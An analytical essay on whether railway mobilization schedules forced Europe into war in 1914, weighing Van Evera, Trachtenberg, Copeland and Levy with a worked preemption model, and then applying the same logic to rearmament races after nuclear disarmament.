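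Mobilizing first helps only if the other side is slow to notice. Russian leaders remembered the Balkan crisis of 1912, when Austria-Hungary had mobilized in Galicia without Russian intelligence finding out, and the Russian command resolved not to let that happen again. Sazonov later wrote that Germany could quietly call up many of its reservists by sending each man a personal notice. He also seems to have believed that Russia could keep its own general mobilization secret. The historian Luigi Albertini, whom Van Evera cites, reports that officials at the Russian foreign ministry were stunned when the German ambassador walked in with one of the red posters announcing it.

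Mobilizing first brought only a small advantage. Van Evera estimates that rivals detected signs of most secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided how to respond within one or two days. A state that mobilized just before its rival did could therefore gain two to four days at most, by turning a lag of one or two days into a lead of about the same length. Judging by how they talked, men like Moltke and Yanushkevich still thought those few days worth having.

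To see whether governments acted on such fears, Van Evera looks at five decisions: Russia's preparatory measures, its partial mobilization, its general mobilization, France's early precautions and the German attack on Liège. Governments tried to hide all of them except the partial mobilization, which suggests that they thought surprise was possible and useful. But they sometimes gave up the chance of surprise. Germany warned both France and Russia of some of its measures, and France held back its full mobilization until Germany had issued ultimatums. Van Evera concludes that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive". This claim is much weaker than Taylor's, and it seems to be about as strong as the evidence will support.

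### A worked example of preemption

A simple calculation shows why the expected cost of being late matters so much. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. A government has to choose between moving and waiting without knowing which its rival has chosen. It loses:

- *a* if it starts the war first
- *b* if its rival catches it waiting
- *c* if both move at once
- nothing if both wait

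Let *q* be the probability, in the government's own judgment, that the rival is already moving. If the government moves, it loses *c* with probability *q* and *a* with probability 1 − *q*. If it waits, it loses *b* with probability *q* and otherwise nothing. Moving gives the smaller expected loss when

(1 − *q*)*a* + *qc* < *qb*

As long as *a* + *b* is greater than *c*, this rearranges to

*q* > *a* / (*a* + *b* − *c*)

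The right-hand side is the threshold, the degree of suspicion above which a government that wants to limit its losses should move.

| Situation | *a* | *c* | *b* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being late is costly | 60 | 80 | 100 | 75% |
| Being late is twice as costly | 60 | 80 | 200 | 33% |
| Moving first looks almost harmless | 5 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| Being late costs no more than moving together | 60 | 80 | 80 | 100% |

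Suppose the government thinks there is an even chance that its rival is moving. Its expected loss from moving is 70. Its expected loss from waiting is 50 if *b* is 100, so it should wait, but 100 if *b* is 200, so it should move. The rival has done nothing different in the two cases, and the government would prefer peace to war in both. A larger loss from being late is enough to make the government act on a suspicion it would otherwise have tolerated. The cult of the offensive raised *b* by persuading leaders that a late army would lose whole provinces.

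The danger grows when each side can guess the other's reasoning. If a government knows that its rival will move on a suspicion of 33 percent, it has more reason to expect a move, so its own *q* goes up. Schelling makes the same point about nuclear forces that could strike almost without warning. He writes that leaders have a stronger motive to strike if they think the other side's leaders are about to find the suspense unbearable.

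The third row of the table is close to Russia's position as Sazonov may have understood it. Van Evera says one of the blunders of July was that the Russians mobilized without fully realizing that German mobilization meant war. A minister who thinks he is ordering a precaution will set *a* near zero, so even a mild suspicion justifies the order. If Sazonov had known what would follow, he would have had to set *a* much higher.

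In the last row, a state that moves second can still protect itself. Schelling thought that two sides with such forces could both safely follow a simple rule, "When in doubt, wait." The formula leaves out one benefit of waiting, that more evidence may arrive. Moltke spent part of the morning of 31 July trying to get a Russian poster. A government that can safely take a few hours to check may never have to act on a guess.

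### The lack of usable intermediate steps

A frightened government might have chosen a smaller precaution if one had been available. Schelling thought Russia had only two options, both bad. A general mobilization might provoke Germany, and a partial one would leave Russia exposed to Germany.

Schelling imagines a hundred miles of rough water between every country and its most worrying enemy. An invader would have needed troopships, while a defender could have relied on shore batteries, railroad guns and submarines. Because anyone could have told these preparations apart, a nervous government could have made itself safer without alarming its neighbor. On the plains of Poland, however, armies used the same regiments and trains for both attack and defense.

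The lack of a purely defensive step also hampered Britain, which wanted peace but could not find anything reasonable to ask of Russia. Van Evera explains that Russia's war plans were offensive, so almost any Russian preparation was a step toward attack. Grey could ask Russia to remain unready against Germany, or he could accept measures that Germany would find threatening. He later wrote that he could only express "pious hopes in general terms". If the Russian staff had had a plan to man its border fortifications and go no further, Grey could have proposed that.

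It is less clear that railways explain why Russia had no plan for partial mobilization. Van Evera suspects that the Russian staff left it unplanned on purpose, because the officers thought it dangerous and feared that civilians would use a plan if one existed. He concedes that there is little direct evidence for this, but it fits the suggestion that the generals exaggerated the technical obstacles when they spoke to Sazonov and the Tsar. If he is right, the officers had effectively ruled out partial mobilization years earlier. Either way, the ministers of July 1914 had no such plan to use, and nobody could write one in a few days.

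He also doubts that a better Russian plan would have saved the peace. In his reading, Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of Russia's partial mobilization, before it knew of the general one. He therefore calls the role of Russia's inflexible plans in causing the war "overblown". This is a problem for those who follow Taylor, because it comes from a scholar who otherwise gives the military plans a great deal of weight. The German plan is harder to dismiss as a cause, because it joined mobilization and attack in one operation, so Berlin could not match Russia's preparations and then wait.

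### The danger of stopping halfway

Schelling says that mobilization in 1914 was hard to stop and, worse, "dangerous to stop". He compares it to rush hour at Grand Central Station, where any halt or slowdown would disrupt everything. The precision that made railways attractive to planners also made their plans fragile. The National Archives remarks that a traveler could say a year in advance where he would be, to the minute. An army moving on such an exact schedule has nowhere to put a train that stops. If the order to halt came on the third day, some units would have their men but no guns, and others would be two hundred miles ahead of their supplies.

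An army in that condition may be weaker than one that never mobilized. Schelling's clearest example is the nuclear bombers of his time. On a warning, the bombers take off to avoid destruction on the ground, and they have to fly toward their targets at once because circling would waste fuel. If their commanders call them back, they land with empty tanks and tired crews, less ready to fight than before the alarm. The same problem would have arisen with missiles that used refrigerated fuel and could not stay fueled for long. In each case, once leaders have readied their forces, they know they will face a period of weakness if they don't attack soon.

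The parallel with 1914 holds only in part, because an army that has finished assembling can sit in its camps for weeks, far longer than a bomber can stay in the air. The danger was greatest during the one or two weeks when trains were carrying the troops. That period had hardly begun when the Tsar withdrew the order for general mobilization on the evening of 29 July, before any reservist had left home. Germany's army could also have waited once assembled, but each day would have reduced the lead over Russia on which its whole plan depended.

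Schelling, quoting the historian Michael Howard, partly blames the "bland ignorance among national leaders" about how their own systems worked. Leaders can't stop short of a point of no return that they don't know about. Van Evera writes that British ministers spent their energy on peace schemes that would work only if there was still time to talk after the armies had mobilized. He guesses that German soldiers kept quiet about the link between mobilization and attack to keep the planned attack on Liège a surprise.

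Schelling also thought that a dangerous situation can make people more careful. He suggests that a canoe may be safer than a rowboat if fear of capsizing stops the passengers from fighting. About five weeks passed between the murder in Sarajevo and the general war, and fear of such a war could have restrained European leaders during that time. The secrecy over Liège may help explain why it did not restrain those in London or St. Petersburg, who had less reason to be careful because they did not know how dangerous the situation was.

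### What the argument has to prove

*Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine about accidental nuclear war, argues that wars are caused by decisions, which an accident can at most trigger. The same is true of mobilization timetables. Taylor's argument must therefore show that the people who gave the orders preferred peace and would have held back if waiting had been safer or a smaller step had been available.

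This view requires *a* in the worked example to be greater than zero. A government that would rather fight on good terms than keep the peace has a negative *a*, because it counts starting the war as a gain. It would move even if it were certain that its rival was doing nothing, and the schedules would affect only when it moved.

Nicholas II fits the argument best. He resisted general mobilization twice, and gave in largely because of the claim that delay or partial mobilization would leave Russia defenseless. The French government also behaved as though it saw serious harm in starting the war, since it accepted a military disadvantage to avoid appearing to attack, though Van Evera thinks its desire to prevent a war was weak at best.

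Germany is the hard case. Van Evera believes that its leaders narrowly preferred peace to a world war against Russia, France and Britain. But he thinks they preferred a war against only Russia and France to peace, as long as Austria-Hungary fought beside them and the German public thought the cause was just. On that account, *a* was negative while they expected Britain to stay out, and became positive only once they realized that Britain would probably fight.

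Van Evera maintains that his thesis holds whatever Germany's aims were. If Germany was aggressive, faith in the offensive encouraged its ambitions, and if it was not, the same faith contributed to the scramble to mobilize first. That defends his thesis about the cult of the offensive, but Taylor's argument is right only if Germany was not aggressive. If Van Evera is right about Britain, the schedules could have pushed an unwilling German government into war only after Grey's warning arrived on 29 July. By then Austria-Hungary had already declared war on Serbia with German encouragement.

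## The view that leaders chose war and the schedules set only its timing

The historian Marc Trachtenberg made the best-known case against Taylor in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*, published in *International Security* in the winter of 1990–91, and restated much of it in the 2017 forum by Jervis and colleagues. He accepts that Germany's war plan tied mobilization to attack, but he argues that the men in charge knew this. If they signed the orders knowing that war would probably follow, they made a choice and were not trapped by the timetable, as they might have been had they thought they were ordering a precaution.

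### What leaders thought mobilization meant

Once Russia called up its whole army, Germany had to attack soon or give up its only current war plan. Trachtenberg calls this common knowledge. About a week before Russia's order, Bethmann said that if war came, it would come from an angry Russian mobilization, before any negotiations, because Germany would then have to strike immediately to have any chance of winning.

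The British ambassador, Sir George Buchanan, had given Sazonov the same warning on 25 July, the day the preparatory period began. He said that if Russia mobilized, Germany would probably declare war at once rather than only mobilize in reply. Russian ministers had already argued about the danger in November 1912, when Sukhomlinov asked for military measures that the prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, thought might well bring on a war. According to Kokovtsov's memoirs, Sukhomlinov replied that war was unavoidable anyway and that Russia would profit from starting it early.

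Trachtenberg also infers from the secrecy of Russia's preparations that the Russians did not think these steps harmless, since otherwise they could have taken them openly. Dobrorolsky, who ran the mobilization section, later wrote that after 24 July the war was "already a decided thing" and the telegrams between governments were mere staging. Trachtenberg thinks that goes too far, but he agrees that the ministers knew they were raising the stakes.

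Van Evera, by contrast, thinks the Russians did not fully understand that German mobilization meant war. But Jagow's reassurance of 27 July covered only a Russian mobilization against Austria-Hungary, and Pourtalès's denial that German mobilization meant war came after Russia had ordered its own. Neither statement can explain why the Tsar gave way on the afternoon of the 30th. Van Evera's point about the secrecy of the attack on Liège is stronger. The leaders probably knew that general mobilization would lead to war, but not how few days they would have left to prevent it.

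### Bethmann's change of course on the night of 29–30 July

For most of July the German government backed Austria-Hungary, believing that Russia would stay out. A Bavarian diplomat in Berlin reported on 18 July that Arthur Zimmermann, a senior Foreign Office official, thought Russian threats were a bluff. In Trachtenberg's account, the news of Russia's partial mobilization on the 29th ended that belief. Before dawn the next day, Bethmann told Vienna that Germany would not let itself be dragged "wantonly and without regard to our advice, into a world conflagration".

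Van Evera thinks the same news made Germany decide to attack. His reading doesn't easily explain the telegram, and Trachtenberg's doesn't easily explain why Bethmann dropped the effort so soon. Trachtenberg tries to explain both. Military preparations can persuade a rival's leaders that a state isn't bluffing and that they must compromise, but also that it is so hostile that they had better fight it now, while they still have a chance. Trachtenberg thinks Bethmann felt both pressures that night and that the second was stronger.

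Moltke demanded at one o'clock the next afternoon that the peace effort end, and those who believe that events escaped control cite this demand. But he did not get the mobilization he wanted that day, because Bethmann kept the army waiting until Berlin had confirmed that Russia had called up its whole army. Even Fritz Fischer, the German historian who blamed Berlin most severely, wrote that the civilians accepted a military disadvantage so that they could blame Russia for the war. A government that can make its generals wait for a political reason still controls them. Bethmann could have kept pressing Vienna, and on this reading he chose to stop.

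Bethmann himself described it differently, telling the Prussian ministers on 30 July that "control had been lost, and the stone had started rolling". That is about as close to Taylor's thesis as any leader came at the time. He may have meant it, but he had also encouraged Vienna for three weeks and would soon have to account for the result.

Trachtenberg's other objection is that no capital gave much attention to the terms of a settlement, which he finds astonishing. In the popular version, which he quotes from Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962), the heads of state tried to avoid war but military schedules forced them into it. A settlement had to give Austria-Hungary satisfaction from Serbia while leaving Serbia sovereign. On 27 July Sazonov told the German ambassador that the powers should build "a golden bridge" for Austria, but at about the same time he cabled Paris that Russia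 would reject any pressure for moderation. He may have been playing for time while his army prepared.

Defenders of the first view have a reasonable answer to this. Vienna kept its demands secret until 23 July, so the other governments had only about a week to study them, consult their allies and propose something. Their slow diplomacy is weak evidence that they wanted war, though it does suggest that most of them still thought somebody else would give way.

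### Did Germany want a general war?

*1914-1918-online's The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes a century of argument in which every consensus has been "fragile and short-lived". The longest-lasting consensus since 1945 formed around Fischer, who argued in *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961) and *War of Illusions* (1969) that German leaders decided in early July 1914 to use the murder in Sarajevo to start a war against France and Russia, and that the Russian mobilization was the pretext they had been waiting for. Admiral Georg von Müller wrote in his diary that the government had "managed brilliantly to make us appear the attacked". A Bavarian officer visiting the War Ministry saw beaming faces and people shaking hands in the corridors.

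If Fischer was right, the timetables hardly mattered, because Berlin would have found another occasion for war. Trachtenberg therefore went back to the documents Fischer cited. In one of them, on 30 July, Bethmann summarized Sazonov's excuses for Russia's partial mobilization, including the claim that Russia did not want war. Fischer presented this as Bethmann's own view of Russia's general mobilization, which Berlin did not yet know about. Fischer's reading made the passage seem to prove that the Germans thought they could keep negotiating after Russia called up its whole army.

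Nearly all historians have also abandoned Fischer's claim that German leaders decided in December 1912 to fight later. At a meeting on the 8th of that month, often called the "War Council", Moltke told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came the better, but the navy said it was not ready. In 1988 Fischer denied that he had ever seen the meeting as a decision for a later war. Moltke was not sure of a quick victory either. As early as 1905 he had predicted that a war against France alone would be long and exhausting.

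The historian Stephen Schuker, another contributor to the forum, thinks Trachtenberg exaggerates these faults and that most of Fischer's readings are convincing. The errors weaken the idea of a long-prepared plan much more than the charge that German leaders thought their position was getting worse and were ready to accept a war in 1914. Bethmann conceded as much in February 1918, when he told a liberal politician, "Lord yes, in a certain sense it was a preventive war". He recalled the generals' advice that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but would not be able to in two years.

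Jarausch (2012), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, first published in 1969, describes Bethmann as a gambler. The chancellor wanted a local war in which Austria-Hungary would beat Serbia, and he accepted the danger that Russia and France might come in because he hoped to split their alliance with Britain. Jarausch calls this a "calculated risk". The gamble failed when Russia ordered general mobilization, the German army pressed to invade Belgium and Britain entered the war. In this account, Bethmann chose to risk a wider war, and the military plans helped to bring it about.

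Much of this rests on the diary of Kurt Riezler, Bethmann's assistant. Jarausch admits that the diary is more an artistic record of moods and conversations than a systematic account of facts, and other historians have since questioned whether the pages for July 1914 are the originals. Those pages are still among the few sources for what the chancellor said in private.

Dale Copeland, a political scientist who also took part in the forum, draws a harsher conclusion from the diary. On 8 July Riezler recorded Bethmann as saying that if war did not come, Germany would "still" have the prospect of splitting its opponents. Copeland infers from "still" that the chancellor's first choice was a continental war and his second a local one. One adverb in a disputed diary is weak evidence for that, but Copeland's general method of asking how each government would have ranked the possible outcomes is useful.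 The table compares his ranking for Germany with the one he attributes to Trachtenberg and the one that Jack Levy, another political scientist, proposed in 1990–91. In the first two rows, "continental war" means one with Austria-Hungary on Germany's side.

| Account | Germany's preferences, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Trachtenberg, as Copeland reads him | Local war, negotiated peace, status quo, continental war, continental war without Austria-Hungary |
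| Copeland | Continental war, local war, negotiated peace, status quo, continental war without Austria-Hungary |
| Levy | Local war, continental war, negotiated peace, world war with Britain as an enemy |

A government with the first ranking takes risks in the hope that its rival will give way. If Germany had the second ranking, it didn't want its rival to give way, and no change in the railway schedules would have saved the peace. As evidence that Germany had the second, Copeland points to its declaration of war on Russia on 1 August, several weeks before the German army expected to fight there. He argues that Berlin declared war so early to stop Vienna and St Petersburg from settling their quarrel.

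Copeland's most striking evidence is a German official's alleged remark on 31 July that the government's only fear was that Russia would accept the ultimatum, but the remark reached print third-hand, in Buchanan's memoirs. Bethmann's telegrams of 30 July also fit Copeland's argument poorly. He has to treat them as part of an effort to shift the blame, although they asked Austria-Hungary to stop at a point where it might have done so.

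Trachtenberg answers the case against Germany partly by pointing to attitudes among its enemies. General Édouard de Castelnau, the second-ranking officer in the French army, wrote on 30 July that France would never have a better strategic opportunity. On 6 August, after the war had begun, President Poincaré thought the worst possible outcome was for Germany to accept an American offer of mediation. Copeland replies that the French believed Germany would attack whatever they did. In his view, they were choosing between fighting with Russia and fighting alone, whereas the Germans could have chosen peace.

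On the schedules themselves Copeland and Trachtenberg agree. Copeland credits Trachtenberg with disposing of the "myth" that they forced leaders into war.

### Levy's middle position

Levy's article, *Preferences, Constraints, and Choices in July 1914*, gives the military plans a larger role. Levy argues that every great power preferred a negotiated peace to a world war, so their preferences alone cannot explain the outcome. He adds the constraints under which they chose, including alliances, domestic politics and inflexible war plans, and their misjudgments, above all Germany's hope that Britain would stay neutral. *The Great War*, in *The National Interest*, similarly blames an accumulation of bad judgments, including Russia's "premature" general mobilization.

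Levy's ranking shows how timing could matter even to an aggressive government. Like Van Evera, he argues that Germany preferred war to peace only while it expected Britain to stay out. Grey's warning came on the evening of 29 July, and Russia ordered general mobilization the next afternoon, so Berlin had very little time to act on the warning. If Copeland is right about German preferences, extra time would have made no difference, so a good part of the disagreement over timetables is about those preferences.

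### Why the war plans were offensive

People also chose the plans that made time so short. The political scientist Jack Snyder argued in *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984) that soldiers favored attack partly because it suited their profession. An army that plans to attack can claim larger budgets and more independence from civilians, and it can decide its moves in advance instead of waiting to see what the enemy does.

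Scott Sagan, also a political scientist, objected in *1914 Revisited* (1986) that the plans served sensible political aims. If France and Russia had both stayed behind their fortifications, Germany could have attacked one and then the other. Each needed its ally to attack early so that Germany would have to divide its army. Germany likewise had to be able to threaten Russia in order to protect Austria-Hungary. On Sagan's account, the alliances caused much of the hurry.

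Snyder answered in an exchange of letters in *International Security* that states could have protected their allies with defensive plans or more limited attacks. Russia's invasion of East Prussia in August 1914 offers evidence for both positions. It alarmed Moltke enough that he sent two army corps east from the campaign in France, as the French had hoped. But Russia lost most of an army at Tannenberg because its troops had set out before they were ready.

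Sagan's argument works less well for the German march through Belgium. Trachtenberg thinks Germany could have stayed on the defensive in the west and fought Russia in the east. Britain would then probably have stayed out, and Poincaré would have found it much harder to take France into the war. Trachtenberg writes that "a child could see the problem" and wonders why no German government dealt with it. Bethmann knew roughly what the army intended and never forced a change, which was also a political choice, though one he made years before the crisis.

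### Mobilizations that ended in war and others that did not

Some armies that mobilized against each other have gone home without fighting, even after months on a hostile border. This should rarely happen if mobilization by itself pushes states into war.

| Crisis | Length | War plan | Cost of waiting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary and Russia, 1912–13 | About three months, December to March | Both armies could stay on their own side of the border | Money, and conscripts kept from home | Both stood down |
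| Egypt and Israel, 1967 | About three weeks, 14 May to 5 June | Israel would destroy Egypt's air force on the ground | For Israel, a stalled economy and a growing threat of losing surprise | Israel attacked |
| India and Pakistan, 2001–02 | About ten months, December to October | India would send armored corps deep into Pakistan | Money, tired troops and several hundred deaths in accidents | Both stood down |

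During the First Balkan War, Austria-Hungary reinforced its troops in Galicia, and Russia kept conscripts past the end of their service. Cambridge University Press' *Beginning the Great War* (2014), a discussion among historians, discusses why earlier Balkan crises had passed without a general war. One of the historians, John Röhl, points to a British warning in December 1912, which came early enough for Berlin to act on. Germany then withdrew its support from Vienna and put off war.

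Copeland attributes the peace to German calculation. Germany had not finished expanding its army or widening the Kiel Canal, which its largest warships needed to pass between the Baltic and the North Sea. In February 1913 Bethmann wrote to Berchtold that forcing a solution then would be "an error of incalculable magnitude". On the same day Moltke told Conrad that a European war had to come sooner or later, but that "the aggression must come from the Slavs".

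Those who blame the plans can reply that this crisis never triggered the dangerous plan. Neither side ordered general mobilization, and Germany didn't mobilize at all. The German staff also still had a plan to deploy mainly in the east, which it dropped in 1913. The crisis shows that two hostile armies can stand ready for months without fighting, but not what would have happened if Russia had called up its whole army.

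**Egypt and Israel.** Egypt openly moved troops into Sinai from 14 May 1967 and a week later closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Most of Israel's army were reservists, and calling them up brought much of the economy to a halt. Egypt relied more on full-time soldiers and could keep them in the desert for longer. Israel's air plan gave it another reason to hurry. It sent almost every combat aircraft against Egyptian airfields and left about a dozen to defend the country, which made sense only if the first strike succeeded.

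These pressures did not by themselves decide whether Israel attacked. In late May the Israeli cabinet considered attacking but chose to wait while the United States tried to reopen the straits. American intelligence thought Israel would win even if its enemies struck first. Menachem Begin, who joined the cabinet on 1 June, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove that Nasser was about to attack, and that Israel had decided to attack him. The ministers chose deliberately, but they did so while delay was doing Israel more harm every day.

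**India and Pakistan.** After gunmen attacked the Indian parliament on 13 December 2001, India blamed groups based in Pakistan and mobilized around half a million troops. Its three armored strike corps were based far from the border and needed about three weeks to get into position. By then Pakistan had deployed its own army, and on 12 January 2002 its president, Pervez Musharraf, promised in a televised speech to act against the militants. The two countries came close to war again in May, after another attack, this one in Kashmir. In October India announced that it would pull back.

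India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons, which was reason enough for caution, so it is hard to credit the outcome to slow mobilization. Still, the three-week delay gave American and British diplomats time to work. Many Indian officers saw the delay as a defect in the plan because they thought it had deprived India of its chance to punish Pakistan. From 2004 the army developed an approach called Cold Start, in which smaller forces near the border would attack within days.

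Three cases are too few and too different to settle the argument, but they do count against the idea that mobilization must end in war. In the two that ended peacefully, the armies could hold their positions without losing the main advantage of their war plans. Israel, like Germany in 1914, could not count on that.

### The time left for bargaining

Trachtenberg concedes more to the first view than his conclusion suggests. He calls it "largely correct" to argue that Russia's general mobilization cut short negotiations that would normally have produced an agreement. But he adds that without the earlier military steps, there would have been little negotiation to cut short. Bethmann turned to diplomacy only when Russia's partial mobilization convinced him that the danger was real. Military preparations therefore prompted governments to negotiate and also reduced the time they had to do so.

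The time between those two effects was very short in 1914, whereas India and Pakistan had months in 2002. News that Russia had called up its whole army reached Berlin less than 33 hours after Bethmann sent his first telegram urging restraint on Vienna.

On 31 July Grey made the best offer of the crisis. He would support any reasonable proposal Germany put forward, and if France and Russia refused it, Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences. The Italian historian Luigi Albertini thought that Grey had probably not drafted the telegram with this offer when Berlin heard about Russia's general mobilization. Even if every minister in Europe had understood exactly what mobilization meant, Germany would have had to draft a proposal, win over Vienna and get an answer from St Petersburg before its own twelve-hour ultimatum ran out.

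## Rearmament as mobilization in the debate on nuclear disarmament

A disarmed nuclear power would keep its scientists, its reactors and its knowledge of how to make a bomb, much as a state that had halted frontier AI would keep its engineers and chips. Its rivals would know that it could rearm in a crisis. For decades strategists have argued over whether knowing this would keep states calm or set off a race to rearm, like the race to mobilize that Schelling saw in July 1914.

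In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) warned that total disarmament would not rule out later arms races. A race might even be more violent if it started from a lower level, because a country gains more by cheating when everyone has few weapons. He thought Americans had stayed calm about Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, because they already had so many arms that no single achievement could upset the balance, and that two countries that each felt "nearly naked" would take such news worse.

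*Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) recounts that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn had the same worry. Suppose a government hides 20 warheads (the number is invented). They would hardly matter against a rival with 2,000, but they would give the government a monopoly if its rival had none. Kahn concluded that larger arsenals might be safer than very small ones, because the discovery of a secret cache would upset the balance less.

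### Schelling's "nervous world"

In 2007 and 2008 four retired American statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, argued in *The Wall Street Journal* for abolishing nuclear weapons, and President Obama endorsed the goal in April 2009. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) objected that hardly anyone had asked why such a world would be safer. He expected the United States, Russia, China, Israel and perhaps a dozen others to keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" for rebuilding their weapons, and to have targets already chosen for preemptive strikes on one another's nuclear facilities. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," he wrote, and the urge to preempt would dominate.

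Disarmament would not erase the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons. No country had them in 1939, yet one invented, built and used them before the war ended. In another major war, nobody would have to invent them. Schelling compared a disarmed nuclear power to Switzerland, which does not really have an army but could have one within a day of deciding to. Whether a country "has" the bomb therefore depends on how many weapons it could produce and by what date. Staff officers compared armies in much the same way before 1914.

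A country that gave up its nuclear weapons could rebuild them quickly. The United States needed about five years to make its first two, but Schelling guessed that India, which had already tested some, might need a few weeks or less, depending on how ready it kept its people and supplies. He also thought a government could easily hide the material, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator and would escape radiation detectors at the bottom of a well. Even a responsible government with no plans to attack would want some within reach in a crisis, and it would have to assume that other responsible governments did too.

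**A government could use its first few weapons to coerce its enemy.** If it finished first, it could bomb the enemy's rebuilding sites and demand surrender while its own stockpile grew. It could instead threaten to attack unless the enemy stopped work and let in "inspectors" or "saboteurs", or it could strike at the enemy's leaders. Schelling added that governments would do all of this in self-defense.

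**Rearmament facilities can be struck.** They would be worth attacking before they had produced any weapons. Intelligence agencies would give the highest priority to learning where they were and how ready they were.

The first two premises make a race possible. The other two make it dangerous to lose, which in the earlier worked example means a higher *b*, the loss a government suffers if its rival catches it waiting. Schelling saw one peaceful way out, which he said only "might, just might" work. During the crisis, the rivals could agree to rearm together, up to a small deterrent force each, and use the disarmament inspectors to check the numbers.

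Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, objects that Schelling and his colleagues took their fear of accidental war largely from a distorted reading of July 1914. This objection weakens 1914 as evidence for Schelling's prediction, but it doesn't refute the four premises, which are about bombs and factories and could be true even if Taylor was wrong about the role of trains in 1914.

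### Schell's answer

The disarmament activist Jonathan Schell accepted the first premise and drew the opposite conclusion. In *The Abolition* (1984), which Ford quotes at length, he argued that countries could safely give up nuclear weapons because nobody could abolish the knowledge of how to make them. "Factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation," Schell wrote. If a country broke the agreement and built an arsenal, its rivals would build their own, and it would return to the old balance of terror having gained nothing. If its leaders could foresee that, they would have no reason to begin.

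He wanted the agreement to allow considerable preparations for making nuclear arms, not just the knowledge of how to make them, and to define how ready each country could be. He also wanted defenses against missiles and bombers, so that a cheating country's small, untested force would face a large, tested defense.

The idea has a forerunner in the American government's Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which proposed that an international authority own the world's dangerous nuclear plants. Because no authority could defend a plant against the country where it stood, the report proposed spreading the plants among the major powers. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others could seize theirs and be at no disadvantage.

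Kahn had doubts about complete disarmament, but he also thought that the ability to rearm quickly could make cheating unprofitable. Ford, a former American envoy for nuclear nonproliferation, uses the term *countervailing reconstitution* for the general idea that a state deliberately maintains the means to build nuclear weapons so that it can respond if anyone else builds them.

### Whether the threat to rebuild would hold in a crisis

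The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought Schell was wrong about how deterrence would work. "Factories cannot deter factories from producing their goods," he wrote; only the finished products deter. He worried that an aggressor might use the interval before weapons were rebuilt to seize a city or a province, finish its first weapons, and then dare a rival that had only just rearmed to start a nuclear war over territory already lost.

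Kahn objected that if a disarmament agreement broke down and one side got well ahead, it might feel obliged to stop the race before a new balance of terror returned, and that the surest way would be to attack its opponent. He imagined its leaders regarding the attack as "a great public service". Ford notes that critics of the scheme usually have in mind the German war plan of 1914, which relied on a similar lead over Russia.

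Defenders of reconstitution have replied, not very convincingly. Michael Mazarr, who edited a 1997 book on such "virtual" arsenals, thought states were highly unlikely to adopt doctrines of launching weapons as they reassembled them. Ford asks why a doctrine would restrain a government that had a brief chance to disarm its enemy. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, thought that once each side had some weapons ready, those weapons would steady the race. Ford answers that if ready weapons steady a crisis, it is hard to see why anyone should give them up.

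Schell's argument also depends on why a country breaks the agreement. If it wants nuclear weapons to match a rival's, the prospect of a matching response takes away its reason for building them. But a weak country may want them because it fears a neighbor's tanks and aircraft. If it would rather both countries had the bomb than neither, its neighbor's threat to rebuild hardly deters it.

### Whether a few bombs would be worth racing for

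The sharpest attack on Schelling's third premise came within months, when Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, denied that a handful of nuclear weapons would be enough to rule the world. Drawing on Ward Wilson, he argued that nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but that destroying cities has never won a war. In the American Civil War, Sherman burned Atlanta and the Union took Richmond, but the fighting ended only when Union forces surrounded the Confederate armies. A few bombs are not much use against armies. If governments believed this, they would have less reason to race and less to fear from a rival that raced.

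This works better against coercion than against preemption. A government that wants to stop its rival from rearming only has to destroy a few facilities, not defeat an army, and Ford reports that several analysts thought conventional weapons might be enough. If so, the facilities would be in danger before either side had a bomb, and Schelling's fourth premise could hold even if his third were false.

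Bollfrass also argued that Schelling had imagined today's rivalries in a disarmed world where they could not exist. He reasoned that the major powers would disarm only after settling their worst disputes, deciding that the weapons were of little use and agreeing on a swift conventional response to any violation. In such a world, he thought, the urge to preempt would be far from irresistible. This is a good argument about the day the treaty takes effect, but a weaker one about the years that follow, since friendly governments can fall out or lose elections. Bollfrass does not answer Schelling's question about what other countries would do if an American party campaigned to leave the treaty.

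The promised conventional response might not work against the largest powers. Ford cites a 1993 RAND study that found it possible to imagine outside forces destroying a new arsenal in a country like North Korea, but very hard to imagine them doing so in Russia or China. He calls such non-nuclear remedies an "alternatives buffer", because states that have them need not rush to rebuild nuclear weapons. The largest powers would have little or no such buffer against each other, and a race between them would matter most.

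### Speed and equal speed

The danger of a race depends on three lengths of time. Let *T*₁ be the time the violator needs to make its first weapons, *T*₂ the time its rival needs, and *D* the delay before the rival starts, which covers noticing the violation and deciding what to do. After this delay, the rival has *T*₁ − *D* to stop the violator by other means, such as sanctions, mediation or force. If it fails, the violator has a monopoly for *D* + *T*₂ − *T*₁. The numbers below are invented.

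| Situation | *T*₁ (days) | *T*₂ (days) | *D* (days) | Time to act before the first weapon | Length of monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow, early warning | 200 | 200 | 10 | 190 days | 10 days |
| Both fast, early warning | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 days | 10 days |
| Rival slower than violator | 200 | 290 | 10 | 190 days | 100 days |
| Both slow, late warning | 200 | 200 | 150 | 50 days | 150 days |

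The first two rows show that slower rebuilding on both sides gives diplomats far more time without lengthening the monopoly. The monopoly lasts longer when the rival rebuilds more slowly or learns of the violation late. Schell and Schelling could therefore both be right, but about different rows. The fears of Schell's critics fit a world where rebuilding is fast or unequal, while Schell's deterrent works best when all sides rebuild at about the same speed and violations are discovered early.

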